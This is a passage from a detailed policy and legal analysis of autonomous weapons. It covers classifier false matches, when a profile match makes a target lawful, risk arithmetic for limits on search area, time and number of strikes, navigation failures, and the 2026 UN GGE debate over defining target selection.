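Shaya's last experiment, the most relevant to false matches, found that the networks tended to mistake vehicles without training images at the test angle for vehicles that had them. Thirty of the 40 vehicle models had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The networks correctly identified 9% of the test images of those ten and labeled 89.5% as one of the thirty. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 models had training images at the test angle.

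However, these networks had to choose one of 40 names, while a weapon's software could have a "none of these" option. Shaya also trained them on public data with limited numbers of images. An army with a large private collection would probably do better, but it would need to repeat the same checks to know by how much.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of ready-made image detectors on 3,316 frames of new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The footage included T-72 tanks and other armoured vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The best detector approached an average precision of 30%, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Training on civilian drone footage improved results on aerial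 views but worsened them on ground views. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need to train detectors on military images.

The test put civilian and military vehicles into a single class, so it measured whether a detector could find a vehicle but not whether it could tell a tank from a van, which a weapon must also do.

There is less evidence from the field. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that photographs in June 2026 showed Russian supply trucks with black and white stripes, which experts think may be an attempt to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* compares the stripes with the tyres that Russian crews had laid on parked aircraft to defeat seekers that match images. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks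 in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says that the effect depends on the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone combines its camera with a thermal one. AI experts quoted in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* say that any vivid pattern will work only for a short time. That seems right, since engineers can add striped trucks to the training images, and the stripes might then make a truck easier to detect. The paint suggests that Russian soldiers are worried about these drones, but nobody has published a count of how many it has confused.

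Learned recognition can also work. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports a successful strike by a Swedish drone that relied on a map a person had drawn. A successful strike shows that the drone can recognise something in its target class. It gives little evidence of what else would have matched, which is the part of a learned profile that its user is least able to know. The best available way to find out is to test the classifier in surroundings like those of the planned attack, with the civilian objects normally found there.

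### Matching a profile and being a lawful target

A perfect match doesn't make an attack lawful. A tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender has the same heat and outline as one that is still fighting. A radar sends the same signal beside a hospital as in an empty field. It may well be a lawful target in both places, but beside the hospital an attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and the radar's signal carries no information about that.

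Under IHL, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would give a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. A hotel becomes one by use while troops are staying in it. A bridge may become one by purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it.

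The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel and then returns to carrying only civilians. The bus may be a lawful target on the first journey but is a protected civilian object on the second. Its shape, engine heat and radar reflection are the same on both, so even a profile that fitted the bus perfectly could not distinguish the two journeys. Better sensors would help only if they could reveal who was on board and why.

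The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, but the UN's July 2026 draft no longer contained this limit. A tank's legal status is less likely than a bus's to change between launch and strike, and a tank is easier to distinguish from civilian objects. The restriction would stop armies from using autonomous weapons against much of what they want to destroy, such as requisitioned trucks and occupied buildings, which are military only by use. Attackers would still need to use judgment. The ICRC accepts that an object's military contribution is only "less variable" when the object is military by nature, and an abandoned tank may offer no advantage worth an attack.

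A weapon can correctly recognize an object that is unlawful to attack. If Ukrainian investigators are right that the software in the drone at Zaporizhzhia looked for objects such as propane tanks, it could have worked without error and still led the drone to a civilian petrol station.

Some people have suggested giving weapons a second profile, of things they must not attack. For example, a munition might call off its strike if it detected a red cross on a vehicle. Moyes has several objections. An attacker in doubt must presume that an object is civilian, whereas this arrangement relies on civilians to show signs that a machine can recognise. Many vehicles serve as ambulances, and dirt or darkness can hide their markings. If soldiers learned that a red cross stopped certain weapons, some might misuse it. A crew might also feel free to launch into places it would otherwise avoid.

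Moyes is more comfortable with a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. Few kinds of protected object appear at sea, and they do so in predictable ways. The same idea is much harder to apply on a road full of refugees. A no-strike profile is probably useful as an extra safeguard, as long as the crew doesn't rely on it when deciding whether to launch.

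### The dispute over profiles of people

Profiles that represent people cause the most disagreement. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on status, conduct and sometimes intention, all of which can change between launch and strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but loses that protection while he is helping the other side. A sensor might record the same movements in both cases.

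Soldiers are easier to classify than civilians, but they can become protected from attack within seconds if they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor like one preparing to shoot. According to the ICRC, launching large numbers of weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

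The ICRC therefore proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. In its 2026 working paper, the ICRC also warns that criminals and armed groups could acquire such weapons, and that police forces could adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

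Moyes's main objection is moral and would apply even if the sensors never made a mistake. He thinks a machine that kills people, including soldiers, because they fit a pattern of data treats them as objects. He objects to profiling people, not to every weapon that kills them. A munition that searches for tanks will kill their crews, but neither Moyes nor the ICRC would ban it for that reason alone.

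The states most reluctant to accept new rules, including the United States and Russia, reply that existing law protects civilians and soldiers who surrender. In their view, whether an attack is lawful depends on how and where someone uses a weapon. They have mostly defended autonomous weapons in general and said less about profiles of people. The United States argued at the CCW in 2018 that automatic target identification could reduce harm to civilians. Moyes quotes a similar argument the United Kingdom made in 2019, that new technology could provide better information and allow smaller, more precise warheads in towns.

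This reply has some force when applied to people. Enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets, and an artillery crew shelling a trench can't see whether someone in it has just raised his hands. Moyes himself accepts that a weapon aimed at people might be permissible under existing law if civilians were effectively kept out of the area while it was active. A closed military perimeter might meet that condition.

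Keeping civilians out of the area does not protect the wounded. A man crawling away from a trench may escape artillery, which is fired at a place, but a weapon that searches for human figures may follow him. If the weapon cannot recognise that he is out of the fight, its precision increases the danger to him. The case for a ban is strongest here, and opponents would need to show that such weapons can reliably recognise surrender and injury, or describe realistic uses in which neither would arise.

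Decoys exist for this profile as well. In *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in November 2026 that Russian forces were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. A mannequin can also fool a tired human operator, so this is weak evidence that the drones were choosing people as targets by themselves.

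### What a narrow class can do on its own

A narrow target class can partly substitute for a small area and a short period. If a munition responded only to one model of missile-guidance radar, no civilian operated that model, and the enemy had no decoys, the munition could search a whole province for a day with little risk of attacking an airport radar. The missile-guidance radar would also remain military by nature all day, unlike the bus.

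The crew would still know nothing about the surroundings of whichever radar switched on, which might be on a hill or in a hospital car park. Its signal would still match the profile if, by evening, the crew's own side had captured the radar and started using it, or the two armies had agreed a ceasefire. If the enemy did have decoys, a narrower profile would give it a more exact signal to copy, and it could place the decoys anywhere in the province, including next to a block of flats.

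## How limits on area, time and number of strikes change the risk

A limit on area restricts what the munition can encounter. If the crew confines it to ten square kilometres of farmland, the buses in a depot 20 kilometres away are safe, however much they resemble the target. The crew can also inspect a small area shortly before launch. A scout drone might photograph every vehicle in ten square kilometres, but it could not do so for a whole province.

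A limit on time restricts how out of date the crew's knowledge can become. The location of a hospital may stay accurate for months, but a report of where a tank column is may be useless within an hour. A column that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction is somewhere within a circle of about 180 square kilometres after 15 minutes, and 11,300 square kilometres after two hours. Roads and rivers make the real area smaller. Because the area grows with the square of the time, a crew that gives a munition eight times as long to find a moving target may have to give it 64 times the area to search.

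Information about a target starts to age at the last observation, which may be long before launch. If the crew relies on a photograph taken six hours before launch, the information is more than six hours old at impact, even if the munition strikes within 15 minutes. A missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how serious the consequences of old information can be. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. According to Σγούρδου's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's reporting, US personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the target database. Four months later, the US government had still not publicly explained the strike, so the evidence about the database comes from the press. The missile was apparently aimed at a fixed location, and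 a limit on its flight time would not have helped.

A limit on the number of strikes restricts the harm one error can cause. Suppose the software mistakes a certain model of tractor for an armoured vehicle. A munition that destroys itself when it strikes can hit one tractor, while a drone with six missiles can hit six. The limit does not make the first mistake less likely where there are only tractors.

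### An illustration with invented figures

A simple model shows how these limits combine. All its figures are invented and describe no real weapon.

A munition searches farmland for tanks. It covers 50 square kilometres an hour and never searches the same ground twice. Each square kilometre contains on average two look-alikes, civilian vehicles that the software might mistake for tanks, and each look-alike has a 0.1% chance of a false match. The munition passes 100 look-alikes an hour, so wrong strikes arise at a rate *a* of 0.1 an hour. There are also 0.02 tanks per square kilometre, so the munition passes one an hour on average, and the software recognises 80% of them. Right strikes therefore arise at a rate *b* of 0.8 an hour.

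The munition has one strike, so the first match of either kind ends the flight. If matches occur at random at these rates, the chance that at least one has occurred by time T, in hours, is 1 − e^(−(a+b)T). The share of first matches that are wrong is a/(a+b), or one in nine. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the munition has made a wrong strike:

a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)T))

The chance of hitting something other than a tank is about 2% after 15 minutes and 9% after two hours. It never exceeds about 11%, because even a munition that flies long enough to almost certainly hit something will hit a tank eight times out of nine.

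The formula has the same form as one that Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) derived at the US Air Force Institute of Technology in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*. Their interest was partly military, since a munition that attacks the wrong object can no longer attack the right one.

The 15-minute limit makes each launch safer mainly because most launches end without a strike. The limit doesn't change the proportion of strikes that are wrong. A crew that keeps launching 15-minute flights until it destroys a tank will still make, on average, one wrong strike for every eight right ones. Short flights improve that ratio only if the crew uses the time between them to check that the tanks are still there and that no more civilians have arrived.

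If the tanks have left and the crew doesn't know, the chance of a wrong strike within two hours is 18%, twice as high as before. Within nine hours it is 59%. When the tanks were there, the munition often hit one and destroyed itself before it could strike something else. Without them, only a false match or the time limit ends the search. A long period is therefore most dangerous when the crew's information is wrong, which also becomes more likely as the period gets longer.

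The calculated risk depends heavily on the chance of a false match. If that chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, the two-hour risk with tanks present would be 54%. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, multiplies the density of look-alikes by the chance of a false match to get a false-attack rate per square kilometre. He writes that earlier analyses had found this rate to be the most important factor in whether such munitions succeed. Testing can help estimate the chance of a false match, but the density of look-alikes depends on where the crew sends the munition. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, takes this density from battlefield intelligence, so the calculated risk will be out of date if the intelligence is.

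Designers can also make the software more cautious, though it will then miss more targets. Kish and colleagues give an example with one real target among many false ones. The setting that gave the best chance of hitting the target, 53.5%, also gave a 31.8% chance of attacking something else. When they capped the chance of a wrong attack at 20%, the chance of hitting the target fell only to 48.3%.

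Kish and colleagues then let the setting vary during the flight. Without a cap on wrong attacks, the best plan was for the munition to attack more readily as time ran out, until it would attack almost anything it met. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. It makes sense if an unused munition is worth nothing and a wrong attack does no more harm than wasting the munition. A time limit could then make the last minutes of a flight the most dangerous. With a tighter cap on wrong attacks, the best plan came closer to a constant setting. Varying the setting improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4%, so in this example a designer would lose little by keeping it constant.

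### A small area with parked vehicles

Now suppose that the crew confines the munition to ten square kilometres containing no tanks and 20 parked civilian vehicles. The software classifies each vehicle once and doesn't change the result. At 50 square kilometres an hour, the munition covers the whole area and classifies every vehicle within 12 minutes. With a 0.1% chance of error per vehicle, the chance that it misclassifies at least one is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. Flying longer doesn't increase this risk, because the munition only passes over vehicles it has already classified.

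On open ground without tanks, the same munition had an 18% chance of a wrong strike in two hours. The small area accounts for the difference, and adding a time limit would barely change the risk.

This assumes that the software classifies each vehicle the same way on every lap. If it classified every vehicle afresh each time, ten laps in two hours would mean 200 separate classifications, and the risk would return to 18%. Real software probably falls between these two cases. In Shaya's experiments with radar images, the networks' accuracy depended on the viewing angle, so a munition might reject a tractor seen from the north but attack it when seen from the west. Designers could reduce this problem by requiring matches from several angles before a strike.

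The result also depends on the vehicles being parked. Suppose that a road crosses the area, one new vehicle arrives every minute, and the munition assesses each vehicle once. In two hours it assesses 140 vehicles instead of 20, and the risk rises to 13%. With ten new vehicles a minute, the risk is about 70%. New look-alikes keep entering the fixed area, much as they came into view when the munition flew over fresh ground. The risk therefore depends again on how long the munition searches, and also on the time of day. The crew could reduce it by launching at three in the morning, when the road is almost empty, or by having soldiers close the road.

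### One munition or twelve

The limit of one strike also reduces the chance of a mistake when there are tanks to find. A drone with plenty of missiles that kept searching the farmland after each strike would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong strike in two hours, whether or not there were tanks, because destroying a tank would not end its search. The munition that destroys itself has a 9% chance when tanks are present.

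Limiting each munition to one strike gives much less protection when a crew launches twelve. If each munition searches its own stretch of farmland for two hours while tanks are present, there is a 69% chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle. If the tanks have left, the chance is 91%, and the twelve munitions make about two wrong strikes on average. A limit on strikes therefore needs to cover the whole attack.

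These figures assume that the munitions make mistakes independently, but munitions with the same sensors and software tend to make the same mistakes. Jacques gives an example with three types of non-target, which the software mistakes for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. Given how common each type is, the average chance of a false report is 10%. If one munition wrongly reports an object as a target, the object is more likely to be of the type that the software mistakes most often, so the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%.

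Shared errors don't necessarily change the average number of wrong strikes, but they concentrate those strikes in fewer attacks. Suppose a type of munition misidentifies one model of tractor as a target. An army might use it for months without a mistake in a region where nobody drives that model, then hit several tractors in a day in the next region, where every farm has one.

Communication between munitions can raise or lower the risk. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) describes a scheme in which a munition reports a target before attacking, and others close enough to receive the report converge on it. If one munition mistook a civilian vehicle for a target, several could then attack it.

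A munition could also wait for a second one to confirm the target before attacking. Jacques simulated this with two munitions searching along the same path. Where false attacks were common, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from about 20% to 49%. Where false attacks were rare, the chance fell from 72% to 70% because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target.

The simulation treated the two munitions' verdicts as independent, which probably makes the scheme look better than it is. In the example with three types of non-target, both munitions would be wrong 1.45% of the time, instead of the 1% that independence implies. Jacques recommends sending munitions along different paths or from different directions so that they are less likely to be wrong about the same object.

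The farmland model also omits enemy deception. It gives each look-alike a small chance of a false match, but a good decoy matches nearly every time. A decoy in an empty field might protect civilians, because the munition would use its one strike on the decoy. The enemy can also respond to earlier strikes, so a false-match rate measured in the first week may be wrong by the third.

The model also counts a hit on a tank as correct even if civilians are standing next to it, so the total risk to civilians may be much higher than these figures.

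### Open sea, desert and town

The same limits give very different results in different places. The table uses invented densities and the same imaginary munition, with a 0.1% chance of a false match, and assumes there are no real targets in the area.

| Place | Civilian look-alikes per km² | Area searched | Time needed | Chance of a wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.01 | 100 km² | 2 hours | 0.1% |
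| Desert | 0.1 | 100 km² | 2 hours | 1% |
| Farmland | 2 | 100 km² | 2 hours | 18% |
| Town | 500 | 1 km² | Just over a minute | 39% |

The search of the town is by far the most dangerous, although it covers a hundredth of the area in about a hundredth of the time. A rule limiting flights to two hours and areas to 100 square kilometres would allow it but forbid a three-hour search of the open sea. No single number of hours or square kilometres separates safe searches from dangerous ones, because the effect of each limit depends on the other limits and on what is in the area.

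Jacques similarly expects a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert to make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van around a motorway junction. Both the class of target and the place contribute to that difference.

Assuming the software is equally accurate everywhere probably understates the risk in the town. Shaya's networks did much worse in surroundings that differed from their training images, so software trained mostly in open country might have a false-match rate well above 0.1% among buildings. A wrong strike at sea is unlikely, but it could hit a ferry carrying a thousand people, so the crew may need to accept only a much lower chance of one.

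Armed forces can also reduce the risk by keeping civilians out of the area. Boulanin and colleagues mention declared exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft, and barriers with warning signs or voice warnings on land. They note that armed forces already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defences. However, exclusion zones are hardest to maintain in towns, where they are most needed, because many civilians need to be there.

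Boulanin and colleagues also tested combinations of controls at a workshop, using fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the surroundings, the target profile and the weapon's characteristics, and concluded that no single combination was likely to suit every case. Bode and Watts want limits on duration and area for loitering munitions, and recommend a separate rule against using them autonomously in populated areas. The table supports such a rule, since the town remained dangerous even under very tight limits on time and area.

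### How a boundary can fail

All these calculations depend on the munition staying inside its area and stopping on time. A boundary is a set of coordinates in the munition's computer, so it works only if the munition can determine its position accurately. Most munitions rely on satellite navigation. An enemy can jam the signal or transmit a false one that gives the munition the wrong position.

A munition that loses its satellite signal can estimate its position from its own measured movements, but the error grows with time. The high-quality inertial systems in airliners drift by very roughly two kilometres an hour, and a cheap munition probably carries a worse one. A square area of ten square kilometres has sides of about 3.2 kilometres, so after two hours without a signal, even a munition with an airliner's system could be searching entirely outside the square while its computer showed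 it at the centre. The crew could leave a safety margin inside the boundary, but longer flights would need a wider margin.

There is good evidence that drones stray in practice. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports figures from Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem. Six of the 39 drones fell on Estonian territory, and one hit the chimney of a power plant. Ukraine says it did not route any of them through Estonia, and Herem saw no reason to doubt this. He said possible causes were errors in setting the routes and Russian air defences, including electronic interference.

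Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia during the period, so at most about 2% of them entered Estonia. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. Stray drones can also travel well beyond the nearest border. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four strayed into the Baltic states during the night before 11 November, and that one of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. One drone reached Estonia that day after crossing Lithuania and Latvia, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for it.

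These drones were flying set routes. A drone that strays while flying to fixed coordinates usually crashes in a field or hits something by chance, but one that strays while searching for a class of target could find a match in a country that is not at war.

Boulanin and colleagues discuss fail-safe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its area or malfunctions. But if a false signal causes the munition's computer to calculate that it is still inside the area, a fail-safe that uses the same position will not activate. The munition needs a second way to check its position, such as comparing its camera view with stored images of the ground, as the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia reportedly did.

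A munition can also stay within its boundary when the boundary is in the wrong place. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre (1999), told Congress that the intended target was legitimate but that planners had located it "in the wrong building".

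In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, his testimony to Congress, CIA director Tenet (1999) attributed the bombing to a series of errors. Several checks could have caught the first error. According to the *Transcript* of a US briefing three days after the attack, a 1992 map showed no building at the new embassy site, and a 1997 map showed an unidentified building. Both maps placed the embassy at its old address, and the intelligence database had not recorded the move either.

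The bombs flew to fixed coordinates, so the case is only an analogy for weapons launched at a class of target, but it is a close one for a crew that relies on no-strike areas. A crew that used the same database to keep a munition away from the embassy would have protected the old building and left the new one exposed. Hamre said that, to his knowledge, no other strike in the campaign had failed in this way, which suggests that such errors are rare when planners examine targets one at a time. But a crew that draws a boundary around a whole district has to trust the map for every building in it.

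Clock faults are the least documented problem in search munitions, but one contributed to 28 soldiers' deaths when a different weapon, an American Patriot air-defence battery, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The battery's software made a tiny rounding error in converting the time, and after about 100 hours of running, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

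An error of a third of a second would hardly matter for a munition with a two-hour limit, but a mistake in setting the limit could matter much more. If a crew in Ukraine entered the cutoff in local time and the munition treated it as universal time, the munition would keep searching for two or three hours longer than the crew intended, even though every part was working correctly.

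## Whether choosing a class counts as selecting a target

A crew that sets an engagement window tightly around one tank has in effect selected that tank, but with a wider window, the same order leaves the munition to find one. Governments have tried to define the line between these cases because it determines which weapons count as autonomous, and much of the dispute has been about the word "specific".

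### One tank, a column, a valley and a province

Before launch, a person may choose an individual target, a specific target group or a target class. Four orders show how these differ.

Suppose a drone is watching a tank behind a barn, and a crew has orders to destroy that tank. The crew has chosen an individual target, so the weapon only has to reach it.

Now suppose the drone is watching a column of twelve tanks. As with the CBU-105, the crew doesn't decide which tank each submunition will hit. But the column is a specific target group, because a person has seen every tank in it and decided to attack them.

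A commander who orders an attack on "armoured vehicles in this province" chooses a class of target. Nobody knows how many of these vehicles there are or where they are, and some that the weapon could hit may not have entered the province yet. No one considers the individual vehicle before the weapon destroys it.

"Tanks in this valley" is harder to classify. If a scout drone counted nine tanks there an hour ago and soldiers have watched the only road since, the phrase refers to nine known objects, much as "the column" does. If nobody has looked, it refers to whatever tanks are there when the munition arrives. The wording of the order, the area and the target profile could be identical in both cases. What the crew knows would differ, and an inspector could not learn this by examining only the weapon.

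### The American definitions

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, mainly distinguishes between a specific group of targets and a class of targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the definitions from the version of 25 January 2023. After activation, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

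A weapon sent against the watched tank or the column is therefore semi-autonomous, and one sent to find armoured vehicles in the province is autonomous. Without the word "specific", the second definition would cover far more. "Enemy air-defence radars" could count as a target group selected by an operator, and the Harpy would become semi-autonomous. The label matters because senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them, while semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt. Yet the definition includes no test of how specific a group must be.

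The word "intended" also matters. A missile that locks on after launch may recognise only a kind of vehicle, but its crew normally has a particular target in mind, as the United States noted in a 2025 paper for the GGE that Sari quotes. Sari adds that if the crew widens the settings so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class within a search area, the missile works more like a search munition. Whether the missile selects its own target therefore depends on how the crew sets it for that flight.

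Intention is a weak test of target selection when the weapon's flight is long. The crew of an anti-ship Tomahawk usually meant to hit an individual warship, but in practice it had selected a class unless it had good reason to believe that no other ship in the search area would match the target.

### How the UN text came to depend on the same word

In 2019 the GGE described autonomous weapons as having autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target". Later drafts replaced "or" with "and", dropped "identify" and then restored it. Delegations that wanted "and" feared that a looser text would cover weapons already in lawful use. Their opponents objected that if a weapon must do all three things by itself to fit the description, a government could exclude it by having a person do one of them.

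People always help identify a weapon's targets. For example, someone has to decide which radar frequencies the Harpy should look for. If that counted as identifying the target, hardly any weapon would be autonomous. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, closed this loophole by stating that a weapon still fits the description even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

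Some delegations then worried that the new sentence might make every ordinary homing missile count as an autonomous weapon, because somebody sets the parameters of those missiles too. In March 2026 the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, added an exclusion for attacks in which people choose "the specific target(s)". By June the wording had become "the specific target or group of targets".

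When the GGE met for its last session on 31 August, subparagraph 25(a) had two sentences with opposing effects. Delegates read both aloud, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The inclusion sentence keeps a weapon within the description even if a person "designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The exclusion sentence removes a weapon when "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" themselves determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". The second "specific" was new, and In den Bosch, who had proposed it that month, called the change stylistic.

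### The argument over "specific group"

Several delegations thought that the new word "specific" was in the wrong place. The ICRC wanted "group of specific targets", because people might otherwise read "group" as a class, "such as tanks in general". On that reading, a weapon that picked its own tanks would fall outside the description. Switzerland similarly said that a specific group might be taken to include "all tanks in a populated area over an extended period of time". Bangladesh argued that only the ICRC's word order made it clear that a person had determined each target in the group.

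Pakistan gave the most careful version of this objection. Its delegate said that armed forces commonly define groups of targets by their characteristics, and that if such a group counts as specific, "the second sentence undoes the first". Pakistan was willing to accept the Chair's wording if the record showed that "a group determined solely by reference to target characteristics" did not count as specific. It was particularly concerned about munitions sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time.

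In den Bosch replied that he had chosen the word order deliberately, because "group of specific targets" would treat each member as an individual target and make the words "group of" redundant. Japan agreed. Mexico instead proposed deleting "group of", leaving "the specific target or targets". Pakistan had already named a similar wording as its first preference, and Austria and Switzerland later said they could support it.

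Under the ICRC's wording, a crew attacking the column must have determined all twelve tanks, while under the Chair's it need only have determined the column. A scout who reports "a tank company moving north on this road" without counting the vehicles has identified a group, but arguably not each target in it.

Other delegations feared that the inclusion sentence was too broad. Israel found "a set of potential targets" too close to "specific group of targets" and worried that the phrase could cover weapons that only carry out an attack on targets people have selected. It preferred to refer to the characteristics of potential targets. China asked to delete the sentence, which it thought might cover ordinary missiles. The United States considered the extra "specific" redundant but would accept it to reach agreement.

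No speaker openly argued that an order to attack tanks in general selects a specific group, although China's deletion would have made that reading easier. The speakers mostly disagreed about whether the wording ruled that reading out.

The transcripts may contain errors, since the UN produces them by automatic speech recognition and warns that they are not official records. The United Arab Emirates appears to say that human programming "could by itself exclude the system", but the delegate then contrasts programming with choosing a target, which makes sense only if the transcript omitted a "not". Russia appears to reject the ICRC's word order, yet later the same morning Brazil counted Russia among those who supported it.

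### The text of 4 September and the Chair's reading of it

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph 25 opens by describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

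Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded how he understood subparagraph (a). According to that day's United Nations transcript, he repeated the key phrases of both sentences, "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" and "specific group of targets". He explained that the people behind the attack must have determined a specific group themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people choose only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the inclusion sentence applies and the weapon stays within the description.

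This gave Pakistan and the ICRC most of the substance they had wanted, while keeping the Chair's word order. It is good evidence of what the text means, but it is the Chair's reading, recorded in an unofficial, machine-made transcript. He presented it as the understanding the whole group had worked from, and invited comments. Only Türkiye asked to speak, and its delegate began by saying she would not discuss paragraph 25. Nobody objected before he suspended the meeting, but delegates were trying to finish that evening and may have had several reasons to stay silent.

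The table applies the American definitions and the Chair's reading to the four orders. The valley has two rows because the result depends on what the crew knows.

| Order | What people have determined before launch | US directive | Paragraph 25, on the Chair's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank under observation | The tank | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon |
| A column of twelve tanks under observation | The column, but not which tank each submunition hits | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon |
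| "Tanks in this valley", counted an hour ago, with the road watched since | The tanks counted | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably not an autonomous weapon |
| "Tanks in this valley", where nobody has looked | A class and an area | Autonomous | Autonomous weapon |
| "Armoured vehicles in this province" | A class and an area | Autonomous | Autonomous weapon |

The valley case is harder if intercepted radio messages show that a particular tank battalion is somewhere in the valley, but nobody has seen its tanks. The crew has identified a formation, which was the Chair's own example, but none of the individual objects that the munition might hit. The Chair's words could support either answer. Treating the battalion as a specific group seems too generous unless the crew also has good reason to think that no other tanks are there. Otherwise a commander could turn almost any class into a specific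 group by naming the unit its members probably belong to.

Paragraph 25 and the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also treat purpose differently. China and Israel wanted the text to refer to what a weapon is designed to do, and India also thought "designed to" was more appropriate. In den Bosch resisted, citing the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. On 4 September he recorded that a system's capabilities are what matter.

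That makes weapons with two modes hard to classify. The later Brimstone can search for armoured vehicles by itself, so it seems to fit the opening words of paragraph 25 whichever mode a crew uses. But when a soldier marks one tank with a laser, people have determined the specific target, and the exclusion sentence seems to exclude the missile. Read literally, the opening words apply to the weapon and the exclusion sentence to a particular attack, so a government could get two answers about whether it owns any autonomous weapons.

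France pointed out that IHL governs every attack, including those with weapons outside the description in paragraph 25, so a narrow description would not create a legal void. The description would determine which weapons any special rules apply to. The report is a set of elements for a possible future instrument, not a treaty.

### Selection as a series of steps

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes target selection as a gradual narrowing from many candidates to one, in which people and machines can share the work. He thinks it is a mistake to treat selection as something a person or machine does at a particular moment, which is the assumption behind the argument so far.

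He uses NATO's procedure for planned strikes as his model. NATO's governing council first approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts find particular candidates and build a file on each. Reviewers then check that the candidate is a lawful military objective and that an attack would fit the rules of engagement. Commanders rank the remaining targets and approve a list. Finally, the pilot or gunner confirms that the object in front of them is the one on the list. People make choices at every stage, so target selection does not happen at any single stage.

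In a Harpy launch, people choose radars as the class of target and set the area and time of the search. The munition then attacks a radar that matches its profile without further human approval. One person could reasonably say that the crew selected the radar, and another that the munition did. On Sari's account, each answer describes part of the process. He concludes that selection is not fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that a definition should focus on which tasks people did and which they left to the machine.

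"Identify" is similarly ambiguous. Sari finds five meanings of it in the GGE's debates: detecting that something is there, confirming that an object is the one already chosen, matching an object to a profile, drawing up the profile before launch, and judging that an object is a lawful target. A Harpy detects a radar and matches it to a profile. People draw up the profile, and nobody judges whether the particular radar is a lawful target before the munition dives. Two governments could therefore agree that an autonomous weapon "identifies" its target and have quite different weapons in mind.

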